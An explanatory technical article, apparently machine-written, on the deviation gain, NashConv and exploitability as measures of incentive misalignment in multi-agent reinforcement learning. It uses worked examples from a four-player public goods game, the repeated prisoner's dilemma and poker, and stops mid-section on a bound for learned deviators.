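# Deviation gains as a measure of misalignment in cooperative multi-agent learning

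## Games, policies and collective welfare

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several software agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives fleets of autonomous vehicles and automated trading as examples.

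People who build multi-agent systems usually care about how well the whole group does, but a learning agent often has only its own reward to guide it. A group may be doing well even though one of its agents could get more reward by behaving differently. The *deviation gain* is the most that one agent could add to its own long-run reward by changing its behaviour while every other agent's behaviour stays the same. Whether the change would hurt the group is a separate question, and answering it requires a few ideas from game theory.

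Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's outcome depends on what the others do. As Murphy notes, game theorists mostly assume that they know the rules and payoffs, and work out how the players should act. In multi-agent learning, the agents normally start without that knowledge and have to discover it by playing.

### Markov games

The standard model is the Markov game, which game theorists call a stochastic game. It consists of a set of states, a transition rule, and a set of actions and a reward function for each agent. At every step, all the agents choose an action at the same time. The current state and their combined choice, called the joint action, determine how likely each possible next state is and what reward each agent receives.

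*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes Commons Harvest, an environment from the Melting Pot test suite in which seven agents move around a map and pick apples. Each apple gives the agent that picks it a reward of 1. Apples grow back at a rate proportional to the number left in the patch, so a patch stripped bare never recovers. The state includes the agents' positions and the remaining apples, and the regrowth rule is part of the transition rule.

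With a single agent, this setting reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that adding agents only replaces the single action with a list of actions and the single reward with a list of rewards. Most of the difficulty of multi-agent learning follows from these two changes.

An agent's *policy* is its rule for acting. It gives the probability of each action in each state, or, where the agent sees only part of the state, for each history of observations. A *joint policy*, written $\pi$, contains one policy for each agent, and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except agent $i$. The *return* of agent $i$ is its expected discounted sum of rewards:

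$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r_i(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the joint action at step $t$, and $r_i$ is agent $i$'s reward function. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 10.

A player's return depends on the whole joint policy, so a high return doesn't prove that the player's own policy is good. Garrido-Merchán works through a two-player zero-sum game. The first player gets a return of 6.71 against one careless opponent, but no policy could guarantee that player more than 4.74 against an opponent that always played its best.

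### Social welfare

Researchers usually represent the group's interest with a single number, the utilitarian *social welfare* $W(\pi)$, which is the sum of all the agents' returns. Willis and colleagues use it, as do most of the methods described in later sections. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) also describes systems that maximise the average reward of agents whose individual rewards differ and may be private. For a fixed number of agents, the average and the sum rank all outcomes the same way.

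The sum of returns doesn't reflect how they are distributed among agents. Two agents with returns of 9 and 1 have a higher total than two agents with 4 each. Murphy gives the product of the returns as a measure that takes fairness into account, and by that measure the second pair ranks higher, since 4 × 4 is 16 and 9 × 1 is 9. Mathematics alone can't determine which measure a designer should choose, so a claim that some behaviour harms "the group" always depends on a choice of welfare function. From here on, the welfare function is the sum unless otherwise stated.

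### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

A policy is a *best response* for agent $i$ if no other policy would give the agent a higher return against the fixed policies $\pi_{-i}$. Fixing the other agents makes them part of the environment, so agent $i$ faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem. Garrido-Merchán stresses that this is exactly true when the other agents stay fixed, but false when all agents are learning at once during training.

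A fixed policy can still produce different actions, because it can react to what other players do. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If they play repeatedly and one player uses *tit-for-tat*, that player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous action.

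With a discount factor of 0.6, steady cooperation against tit-for-tat has a return of 7.5. Garrido-Merchán computes the best response, which alternates between defecting and cooperating and has a return of 7.81. Each defection earns a reward of 5, and the player then accepts 0 for one round to restore the partner's cooperation. When the discount factor is above two thirds, steady cooperation is the better policy. The value of deviating therefore depends on how the others' policies respond to it and on how heavily future rewards are weighted.

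A *Nash equilibrium* is a joint policy in which every agent's policy is a best response to the others, so no agent can do better by changing its policy alone. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect, because defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Both players then get 1, although they would each get 3 if they both cooperated. A Nash equilibrium can therefore leave every agent worse off than another joint policy would.

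### Shared rewards and mixed motives

In a *common-payoff game* all agents receive the same reward, so their interests cannot conflict. Several well-known benchmarks have this form. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) lists the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, the card game Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked among those that test coordination under a shared team objective. A joint policy that maximises the common return is always a Nash equilibrium, because an agent could only raise its own return by raising the common return, which is already at its maximum.

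Agents that share a payoff can still settle on a poor outcome. Garrido-Merchán gives a small game in which two agents each pick 0, 1 or 2 and receive the same payoff. They get 10 if both pick 0, 6 if both pick 1, and 4 if both pick 2. If one picks 0 and the other picks 1, they get −20, and any other mismatch gives 0. Early in training, when the partner is still choosing at random, the expected payoff is −3.33 for picking 0, −4.67 for picking 1 and 1.33 for picking 2. Agents that learn separately from such experience drift towards 2 and end up with 4 instead of 10. This outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that switches away from 2 alone reduces the payoff to 0, so the agents' failure is one of coordination.

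In a *mixed-motive game*, each agent has its own reward, and the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Coopetition-Gym v1* lists supply chains, joint ventures and open-source coalitions as real examples, and notes that benchmark builders have covered such games less systematically than pure teamwork or pure competition. The best-known mixed-motive games are social dilemmas, in which agents who each do what is best for themselves make the whole group worse off.

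In Commons Harvest, an agent that picks an apple keeps the whole reward, but the apples then regrow more slowly for everyone. Willis and colleagues trained agents in this game on their individual rewards, adding players one at a time. With two, three or four players, the group's results stayed good in all five training runs. With five to seven players, the results collapsed because the agents stripped the patches early and nothing grew back.

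Researchers use the word "cooperative" for both kinds of game, which can mislead newcomers. Du and colleagues divide cooperative multi-agent learning into a team-based branch, in which all agents share one reward, and a mixed-motive branch. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) also places work on social dilemmas under "cooperative AI", meaning the design of systems whose results benefit the group as a whole. Readers therefore have to check the reward functions to know whether a paper on cooperative agents concerns agents with no conflicting interests or agents that would each earn more by exploiting the others.

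### A public goods game with four players

The following sections use one small social dilemma as a running example, which makes their measures and methods easier to compare. Four players hold 1 unit each. Each player either contributes the unit to a common pot or keeps it. The pot doubles, and all four players share it equally, whether or not they contributed.

Suppose that $k$ players contribute. The pot grows to $2k$ and each player's share is $k/2$. A contributor ends up with that share and nothing else:

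$$\text{contributor: } \frac{k}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{free rider: } 1 + \frac{k}{2}$$

Social welfare is $4 + k$, because the players start with 4 units between them and every contribution creates one more.

| Contributors | Each contributor gets | Each free rider gets | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | – | 8 |

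If all four contribute, each ends with 2. If one keeps its unit while the other three contribute, the free rider ends with 2.5 and the others with 1.5 each.

A player always earns more by free riding, whatever the others do. If $m$ of the other three players contribute, a player earns $(m+1)/2$ by contributing and $1 + m/2$ by keeping its unit, which is half a unit more for any $m$. The game doubles each contributed unit and splits it equally among the four players, so the giver gets back only half a unit and the other three together receive one and a half. Contributing therefore lowers the giver's payoff by 0.5 and raises the total by 1.

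The only Nash equilibrium is therefore the one in which nobody contributes, and welfare there is 4, half the maximum. The game also meets the conditions that Willis and colleagues set for a social dilemma: welfare is higher whenever a player cooperates, a player can be better off defecting, and everybody prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. The same conflict arises with $n$ players and any multiplier above 1 and below $n$, because a contribution then adds to the total but returns less to the giver than the amount given.

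Experimenters have long run this game with people. In *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, 751 online workers played it once in groups of four, with 40 cents each. They could give any amount in steps of two cents. The payoffs had the same proportions as above, with each player earning 80 cents if all gave everything and a lone free rider earning a dollar. *Is intuition really cooperative?* uses 40 pence and describes the dilemma as a loss to the giver of half a penny on each penny contributed. *Neural traits characterize unconditional cooperators, conditional cooperators, and noncooperators in group‐based cooperation* describes doubling as the classic and most widely used multiplier.

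As a Markov game, the four-player game has one state and lasts one step, so a player's return is its payoff and its policy is its probability of contributing. This keeps the arithmetic short but rules out tit-for-tat, because players cannot respond to a free rider in a later round.

### What a mechanism designer does

Game theorists usually take the rules as given and study how the players will act. A *mechanism designer* starts from the intended behaviour and looks for rules under which self-interested players will produce it. One common tool is the *transfer*, a payment or fine that changes what an action is worth to the player. Rules are *incentive compatible* if no agent can gain by departing from the intended behaviour. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and the intended behaviour is to bid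 what the item is worth to you. If the item is worth 10 to you and the best rival bid is 7, an honest bid wins at a price of 7, for a surplus of 3. A bid of 12 does no better, and a bid of 5 loses the item. If the item is worth only 5 and the best rival bid is still 7, an honest bid loses and costs nothing, while a bid of 8 wins at a price of 7, for a loss of 2. Lying never helps, because your bid affects whether you win but not the price you pay if you do.

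Honest bidding in that auction is best whatever the rivals do. A weaker form of incentive compatibility requires only that the intended behaviour be best as long as the others stick to it, which is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. The public goods game fails even this weaker test if the designer wants all four players to contribute, since each would do better by keeping its unit while the other three give. A designer could fine free riders, let a third party make decisions for players who agree to it, or accept only joint policies from which no agent gains by departing. Garrido-Merchán argues that whoever writes the reward functions of learning agents is likewise writing the rules of a mechanism, and that with several agents the resulting behaviour is an equilibrium of those rules, though not necessarily the intended one.

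## How the deviation gain is defined

In symbols, agent $i$'s deviation gain under a joint policy $\pi$ is

$$\Delta_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi'_i} J_i(\pi'_i, \pi_{-i}) - J_i(\pi)$$

The last term, $J_i(\pi)$, is the agent's current return. In the first term, $J_i(\pi'_i, \pi_{-i})$ is the return the agent would get if it switched to a candidate policy $\pi'_i$ while the others kept theirs. The maximum is over all candidates, so a policy that attains it is a best response. When all four players contribute in the public goods game, a player that stops contributing while the others continue raises its return from 2 to 2.5, so each player's gain is 0.5.

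The gain is never negative, because the candidates in the maximum include the agent's present policy, which gives a difference of zero. The gain is zero exactly when no candidate does better than the present policy, which makes that policy a best response. All the gains are therefore zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, where every agent is playing a best response.

In a one-step game, trying each action in turn is enough to find a player's best deviation, because a policy that mixes actions earns a weighted average of what the actions earn separately, and an average can't exceed its largest component. Suppose player $i$ in the public goods game contributes with probability $p_i$. Contributing always earns 0.5 less than keeping, so the player's gain is $0.5\,p_i$ whatever the others do. A player that contributes half the time has a gain of 0.25.

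### Combining the gains of several agents

A group of $n$ agents has $n$ gains, and researchers usually reduce them to one number by taking the largest, the sum or the average. The sum is usually called *NashConv*. In the public goods game, each contributor has a gain of 0.5 and each free rider has a gain of 0.

| Contributors | Largest gain | Sum (NashConv) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
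| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

The largest gain is the same for one contributor as for four, so it doesn't show how many agents have a reason to deviate. The average does depend on how many do, but it can hide one strong incentive among many weak ones. If one agent in a hundred could gain 10 and the others nothing, the average would be 0.1. The sum lies between the largest gain and $n$ times the largest gain.

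Each term in NashConv is the gain one player would get by changing policy while the other three keep contributing. A NashConv of 2 therefore doesn't mean that the four contributors could earn 2 more by all deviating. If all four kept their units, each player's payoff would drop from 2 to 1. *Preference-CFR* (2024), a paper on computing game strategies, connects the name NashConv with the possibility that several players deviate at once, but the formula doesn't include joint deviations.

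The word *exploitability* is more confusing because authors use it for all three summaries. Murphy uses it for the average gain in two-player zero-sum games. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) uses it for the sum, and *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses it for the largest gain. Applied to the public goods game with three contributors, these conventions would give 0.375, 1.5 and 0.5, respectively.

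The deviation gain is easiest to interpret in a two-player zero-sum game such as matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails, and the first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose the second player shows heads 70% of the time and the first player shows heads half the time. The first player's expected return is 0, but always showing heads would earn 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, so the first player's deviation gain is 0.4. The second player's gain is 0 because no strategy does better against an even mix. Since whatever one player wins the other loses, 0.4 is also what the second player would lose on average against the best possible opponent.

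That second reading holds only in zero-sum games. In the public goods game, a lone free rider gains 0.5, while the other three players lose 0.5 each. The deviation gain counts only the free rider's gain. Measures that also count the loss to the group need a welfare function.

### From approximate equilibrium to a measure of misalignment

The oldest use of the deviation gain is as a tolerance. An *ε-equilibrium* is a joint policy at which no agent's gain exceeds ε. Researchers need some tolerance because, as Murphy explains, computing an exact Nash equilibrium belongs to a class of problems for which nobody expects an efficient general algorithm. They also need it for games known only through simulation, where *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) uses ε-equilibria because they suit statistical estimation.

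That paper calls the deviation gain *regret*, a word with a slightly different meaning in work on learning. Murphy defines regret over a series of episodes in which the policies may change, as the difference between the total reward an agent would have received with the best single replacement policy and the total it did receive. If no agent's policy changes over $E$ episodes, the regret is $E$ times the deviation gain.

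The sum became a standard measure through research on games such as poker. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) used NashConv to compare training methods on Leduc poker, a small game with six cards and two rounds of betting. They noted that poker researchers already used the metric and that it can be interpreted as a distance from a Nash equilibrium. They also measured winnings against a fixed set of opponents. An existing method, neural fictitious self-play, eventually reached a lower NashConv, meaning its policies were harder to exploit, but the new methods won more against the fixed opponents. A policy that is easier to exploit can therefore still win more against weak players.

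Two years later, *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019) put these definitions into a widely used form. OpenSpiel is a software library of games and learning algorithms, and its documentation defines each player's incentive to deviate, the ε-equilibrium and NashConv. It presents NashConv as a common way to track how fast an algorithm converges to equilibrium. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) still uses it this way, with lower values meaning better-trained policies.

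Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026) use the deviation gain for a different purpose in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a survey of systems in which several large language models act as agents. They write that misalignment arises when an agent can maximise its own reward without necessarily improving social welfare, and they introduce the deviation gain "to quantify this misalignment". In their view, a cooperative mechanism should make the gains small while raising welfare, and they also state this goal as a constrained optimisation problem.

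The change of purpose matters because the formula for the gain does not include welfare. Someone testing a poker algorithm wants the gains to reach zero because equilibrium is the target. In the public goods game, however, NashConv is 0 when nobody contributes and welfare is lowest, and NashConv is highest when everybody contributes. A low value is therefore desirable only if the agents' behavior is also worth preserving.

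### One step or the whole return

Hao and colleagues also write the gain with different terms. Where the definition above has long-run returns, theirs has rewards for a single step:

$$\max_{\pi'_i} \mathbb{E}\left[R_i(s, a'_i, a_{-i})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[R_i(s, a)\right]$$

Here $R_i$ is agent $i$'s reward function, $s$ is the state, $a$ is the joint action under the current policies, and $a'_i$ is the action agent $i$ would take instead. The two versions agree in a one-step game but can disagree completely in a longer one, because the one-step version leaves out everything that happens after the deviation.

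Suppose that the four players repeat the public goods game forever with a discount factor $\gamma$. Each contributes until somebody keeps a unit, and from the next round on nobody contributes again. Game theorists call this policy *grim trigger*. While everyone contributes, each player earns 2 per round, so the return is $2/(1-\gamma)$. A player that starts keeping its unit earns 2.5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, because the others have stopped contributing. The change in its return is

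$$\left(2.5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) - \frac{2}{1-\gamma} = 0.5 - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

The first term on the right is the extra half unit in the first round, and it is the only term in the one-step version. The second is the loss of one unit in every later round. The two cancel at a discount factor of 1/3, and above 1/3 deviating lowers the deviator's return. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the deviator gains 0.5 and loses 9, so its return falls by 8.5.

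More complicated deviations do no better against grim trigger. After the first defection, a player that goes back to contributing gets 0.5 per round instead of the 1 it would get by continuing to defect. Waiting a few rounds before defecting only discounts the same profit or loss. The whole-return gain is therefore $0.5 - \gamma/(1-\gamma)$ when that number is positive and zero otherwise, since the player can always keep its present policy.

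If the players instead contribute in every round whatever anyone does, their behavior and welfare are the same as long as nobody defects. But a free rider now collects the extra half unit in every round, which adds up to $0.5/(1-\gamma)$.

| How the other players respond to a defection | One-step gain | Whole-return gain, $\gamma = 0.2$ | Whole-return gain, $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| They keep contributing | 0.5 | 0.625 | 5 |
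| They stop contributing forever | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The one-step figure is too low in the first row and too high in the second. Keeping the others fixed therefore has to mean fixing their policies, including how they react, rather than the actions they took. A recording of past play isn't enough to find the gain, because both groups would produce the same recording until the first defection.

The deviation gain depends on how severely the other players punish a defection, as well as on whether they punish it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.6, defecting against a cooperator gains 2 in a single round. If both players use tit-for-tat, which punishes a defection for only one round, the whole-return gain is still 0.31. Garrido-Merchán shows that grim trigger, which punishes a defection forever, makes cooperation self-enforcing once the discount factor reaches 0.5.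 Against a grim-trigger partner, cooperating returns 7.5 and defecting returns 6.5 at a discount factor of 0.6, while at 0.4 cooperating returns 5 and defecting returns 5.67. He warns that an experiment reporting defection at 0.4 and cooperation at 0.6 has measured this threshold and not a property of the learning algorithm.

Papers from 2026 used *deviation gain* in more than one sense. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026), which studies populations whose members take guidance from language models, uses the term to mean a difference in discounted payoffs over a repeated game. Its proofs bound what a deviating model can gain in each phase of play, after accounting for the punishment that follows.

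### How small advantages add up

One can still find the whole-return gain from single steps, provided that each step takes account of its consequences. Let $V_i(s)$ be agent $i$'s expected return from state $s$ when everyone follows $\pi$. The *advantage* of an action is what agent $i$ gains by taking it once and then going back to its usual policy:

$$A_i(s, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_i(s, a) + \gamma V_i(s')\right] - V_i(s)$$

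The other agents' actions come from their policies, and $s'$ is the next state. If policies depend on the past, the state has to include the relevant history. Unlike the one-step gain, the advantage includes $V_i(s')$, so it reflects a punishment that starts in the next round.

Now let the agent switch to $\pi'_i$ for good, and add up its discounted advantages along the way. Each step contributes its reward, plus $\gamma V_i$ of the next state, minus $V_i$ of the present one. The value terms cancel between neighbouring steps, and only $-V_i$ of the starting state remains. What is left is the deviator's return minus the return it had before:

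$$J_i(\pi'_i, \pi_{-i}) - J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t A_i(s_t, a_{i,t})\right]$$

The expectation on the right is taken over the states and actions that occur after agent $i$ switches policy. If no advantage exceeds $\varepsilon$ in any state, the sum is at most $\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \dots = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, advantages of 0.01 could add up to a deviation gain of 1. An agent can therefore gain considerably from changing its whole policy even when it seems to gain almost nothing from deviating at any single step.

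The bound is sometimes exact. Against players who always contribute, keeping the unit has an advantage of 0.5 in every round, so the gain equals the bound, $0.5/(1-\gamma)$. Against grim trigger, the first defection has an advantage of $0.5 - \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. After the punishment has begun, contributing has an advantage of −0.5. Above a discount factor of 1/3, both advantages are negative, so no deviation of any length can increase the player's return.

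Some researchers average the gains over states instead of requiring a small gain in every state. *Learning Nash Equilibrium for General-Sum Markov Games from Batch Data* (2016) defines a *weak* ε-equilibrium, in which a weighted average of the gains over states and players is at most ε. This weaker requirement makes it easier to apply results from learning theory, which typically bound average errors. But with one contributor and three free riders in the public goods game, the simple average is 0.125 even though one player could gain 0.5. Similarly, a large gain in a state with little weight can barely affect the average in a game with many states.

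### Units, bonuses and permitted deviations

A deviation gain has the same units as the rewards. Multiplying an agent's rewards by 100 multiplies its gain by 100, while adding a constant to every reward leaves the gain unchanged, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. Neither change affects which joint policies are equilibria. The online workers who played the public goods game with 40 cents each could have gained 20 cents by free riding on three full contributors, which is the same incentive as 0.5 units when the endowment is 1 unit.

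A tolerance such as ε = 0.1 therefore has no meaning unless the range of the rewards is known. The definition in *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* assumes payoffs between 0 and 1. Payoffs in the public goods game run from 0.5 to 2.5, so rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 would halve the gain to 0.25. If agents have different reward scales, the sum and the average of their gains mostly reflect the agent with the largest scale. The gain also depends on how the return is defined. OpenSpiel doesn't discount rewards, and Garrido-Merchán multiplies repeated-game returns by $1-\gamma$ to put them on the scale of a single round. On that scale, the gain of 5 from free riding on unconditional contributors becomes 0.5.

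Training bonuses can also distort the deviation gain. Many algorithms add an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for random behaviour that keeps agents exploring. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of three actions worth 1, 0.5 and 0. With a bonus weight of 1, the policy that maximises reward plus bonus picks the most valuable action only 51% of the time and scores 1.68. Its deviation gain is zero when measured by that score, but its expected reward without the bonus is only 0.66, so it could gain 0.34 by always picking the most valuable action. He recommends measuring exploitability on the original game without the bonus.

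The deviation gain also depends on which replacement policies the maximum includes. In the prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.6, for example, steady cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner returns 7.5. If the deviator must play the same action in every round, its only alternative is constant defection, which returns 6.5, so its gain is zero. If it may also randomise with a fixed probability, cooperating with probability 5/6 returns 7.54. If it can respond to the previous round, its best response is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which returns 7.81. The gain rises from 0 to 0.04 to 0.31 although the game and the partner stay the same. Allowing more deviations can raise the gain but never lower it, so a reported gain of zero applies only to the deviations that the researchers considered.

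Memory has the opposite effect when the other agents have it, because they can then punish deviations. Garrido-Merchán notes that agents without memory can sustain only mutual defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while one bit of memory is enough to sustain cooperation. He also recalls the *folk theorem*, which applies to repeated games in which players see all past actions. If the players are patient enough, almost any feasible division of payoffs can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold it to. In the prisoner's dilemma, this includes an average of 3 per round for both players, but also 4.3 for one and 1.01 for the other. All the gains are zero in both cases, so we can learn very little from zero gains alone about how well anyone is doing.

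### Why a small gain doesn't mean a similar outcome

A joint policy with small gains need not be close to an equilibrium, and its payoffs need not be close to those of an equilibrium. Murphy mentions a two-player game in which one ε-equilibrium with ε = 1 has very different payoffs from the only Nash equilibrium. The game below has this property. The first player chooses the row, the second chooses the column, and each cell lists the first player's payoff before the second's.

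| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

The second player always does better with C, and the first player's best response to C is A, so the only equilibrium is (A, C), where each player gets 100. At (B, D), each player gets only 1. The first player would lose 1 by switching alone, and the second would gain 1. Since neither can gain more than 1 by switching alone, (B, D) is a 1-equilibrium, but both players would have to switch to reach (A, C).

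A stricter tolerance doesn't solve the problem in general. Changing the payoff of 2 to 1.01 would make B and D a 0.01-equilibrium, still with a payoff of 1 instead of 100. In any single finite game, ε-equilibria approach exact equilibria as ε shrinks to zero, but how small ε has to be depends on the game. When researchers describe NashConv as a distance from equilibrium, the distance refers to how much agents could gain by deviating, not how far their policies or payoffs are from equilibrium values.

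In the public goods game, by contrast, the approximate equilibria have higher welfare than the exact one. If each player contributes with probability 0.1, every gain is 0.05 and welfare is 4.4, compared with 4 at the equilibrium. A limit of ε on each gain allows contribution probabilities up to 2ε, so welfare can reach $4 + 8\varepsilon$. At ε = 0.5, welfare can reach its maximum of 8, and every joint policy is an ε-equilibrium. Liu and colleagues study this trade-off as the *Exploitability Welfare Frontier*, the highest welfare possible when no player's gain may exceed a given limit.

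A player's deviation gain can also be small because it rarely makes a bad choice. The player who contributes with probability 0.1 loses 0.5 each time it contributes, so its gain is only 0.05. The 2023 survey describes a stricter concept, the *well-supported* ε-equilibrium, which requires every action a player uses to be within ε of the best one. Under this definition, the same joint policy needs an ε of 0.5 instead of 0.05. Even a tiny chance of contributing would require an ε of 0.5, so the stricter measure can jump when a policy barely changes, while the deviation gain changes gradually.

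## Estimating the gain for learned policies

In a single round of the public goods game, a player has only two actions to compare. A trained agent may act thousands of times in an episode, and its policy is often a neural network that is far too large to write out as a table. To estimate such an agent's deviation gain, researchers use the fact that agents with fixed policies are part of the environment:

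1. Freeze the other agents' policies. These agents still react to what happens, but they stop learning.
2. Run the simulator with the frozen agents inside it, so that agent $i$ faces a single-agent problem.
3. Search for the policy that gives agent $i$ the highest return in that problem. An agent that follows this replacement policy is a *deviator*.
4. Run fresh episodes with the deviator and with agent $i$'s present policy, and subtract the present policy's average return from the deviator's.

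Each agent needs its own search, although interchangeable agents can share one. Most of the difficulty lies in the search itself.

### Exact best responses in small games

When a game has few states, dynamic programming finds the best response exactly. Let $V_i^*(s)$ be the highest return that agent $i$ can get from state $s$ against the frozen agents. It satisfies the Bellman equation

$$V_i^*(s) = \max_{a_i} \mathbb{E}\left[r_i(s, a_i, a_{-i}) + \gamma V_i^*(s')\right]$$

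where the other agents' actions $a_{-i}$ come from their frozen policies. A program can start with any guess for the values and apply the equation repeatedly until they stop changing.

Suppose the four players repeat the public goods game with a discount factor of 0.9 and forgive one defection. Everyone contributes until somebody defects for a second time, and from the next round on nobody contributes. If nobody ever defects, each player's return is 20. A deviator only needs to track how many times it has defected, so there are three states to solve.

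| Defections so far | Return from contributing now | Return from keeping the unit now | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 + 0.9 × 20.5 = 20.45 | 2.5 + 0.9 × 20 = 20.5 | 20.5 |
| 1 | 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20 | 2.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 11.5 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 10 |

The best response is to defect in the first round and contribute from then on. It returns 20.5, so the deviation gain is 0.5.

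Hidden information makes the calculation harder. A poker player can't see the opponent's cards, so they have to choose the same action in every situation that looks the same to them. A group of such situations is called an *information state*. The program weights each possible hand by how likely the opponent's policy is to have led to the present point, and works backwards from the ends of the game. As *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes, this requires a pass through the full game tree, which quickly becomes impossible as games get larger.

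Better software has raised that limit. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) provides software for exact calculations in five two-player games, including a version of liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. The games have between 6 and 27 million information states, and each calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds on ordinary hardware. The program saves memory by listing each player's sequences of observations and actions instead of storing the whole game tree. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of representation to find exact best responses by linear programming.

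Deviation gains can also be calculated exactly in some games that aren't zero-sum. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (Naboulsi, 2026) studies takeover auctions in which two bidders receive noisy signals of a company's value. Profits depend only on that value and the two bids, so Naboulsi could store the game in small tables and calculate how much each bidder could increase its own profit by deviating. At the equilibria he computed, the two gains added up to less than 0.01.

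To compare training algorithms, Naboulsi also scored the auctions as zero-sum games, rewarding each bidder with its profit minus its rival's. He warns that this changes the bidders' incentives, because a bidder then benefits from hurting its rival. The same change would double the gain in the public goods game. When all four players contribute, each player's payoff minus the others' average is 0. If one player free rides, it gets 2.5 and the others get 1.5, so its gain is 1 instead of 0.5. A gain meant to measure an agent's incentives therefore has to use the reward the agent actually receives.

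### Learned best responses in large games

When a game is too large to calculate the best deviation exactly, researchers look for a good one instead. Poker researchers developed an early method, *local best response*. *OpenHoldem* (2020) describes a deviator that looks only one action ahead and assumes that both players will then check or call until the hand ends. The method is fast, but it relies on a rule of thumb specific to poker.

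Timbers, Bard and colleagues replaced the rule of thumb with reinforcement learning in *Approximate Exploitability* (circulated in 2020, published in 2022). Their algorithm, ISMCTS-BR, trains a neural network together with a tree search like that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games. Before each action, the deviator guesses the opponent's hidden information many times, using the opponent's known policy to calculate how likely each possibility is. For each guess, it plays forward through the tree, choosing its own actions by search and taking the opponent's from the frozen policy. The network estimates the value of positions where the search stops, and it learns from the games' final results and the actions the search favoured.

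Timbers and colleagues tested the algorithm on policies whose exact exploitability they knew. They compared it with local best response on three very simple policies in a two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Each figure below is the sum of the two players' gains, in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand.

| Frozen policy | Learned deviator | Local best response | Exact value |
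|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always calls | 2,270 | 2,310 | 2,330 |
| Plays at random | 7,960 | 5,690 | 8,800 |

Local best response did slightly better than the learned deviator against the policy that always calls, which behaves exactly as the rule of thumb assumes. Against random play, local best response found only 65% of the available gain, while the learned deviator found 90%. Against rough approximations of equilibrium play in seven small games, the learned deviator found between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exact value. The experiments needed a lot of computing power, with each using roughly 128 of Google's specialised AI chips just to generate the games.

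Smaller games need much less training. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained an agent called Solly to play Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, and tested it in a three-player version. For each of the three seats, they trained a separate deviator for a million steps against two frozen copies of Solly. The deviators won about 1 unit per round against an early version of Solly. Against later versions, they won about 0.25, and their seat made no material difference. A player that won every round with a successful bid would have averaged 2.

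These figures are the deviators' winnings, before subtracting what Solly would have won in the same seat. Liar's Poker is zero-sum, so three copies of Solly win nothing on average across the three seats. The deviators' winnings averaged across the seats therefore equal their average gain, although winnings and gain may differ in any one seat.

### When a small estimate means a weak search

A learned deviator can't do better on average than a best response. If $\hat{\pi}_i$ is the policy that the search finds, then

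$$J_i(\hat{\pi}_i, \pi_{-i}) - J_i(\pi) \leq \Delta_i(\pi)$$

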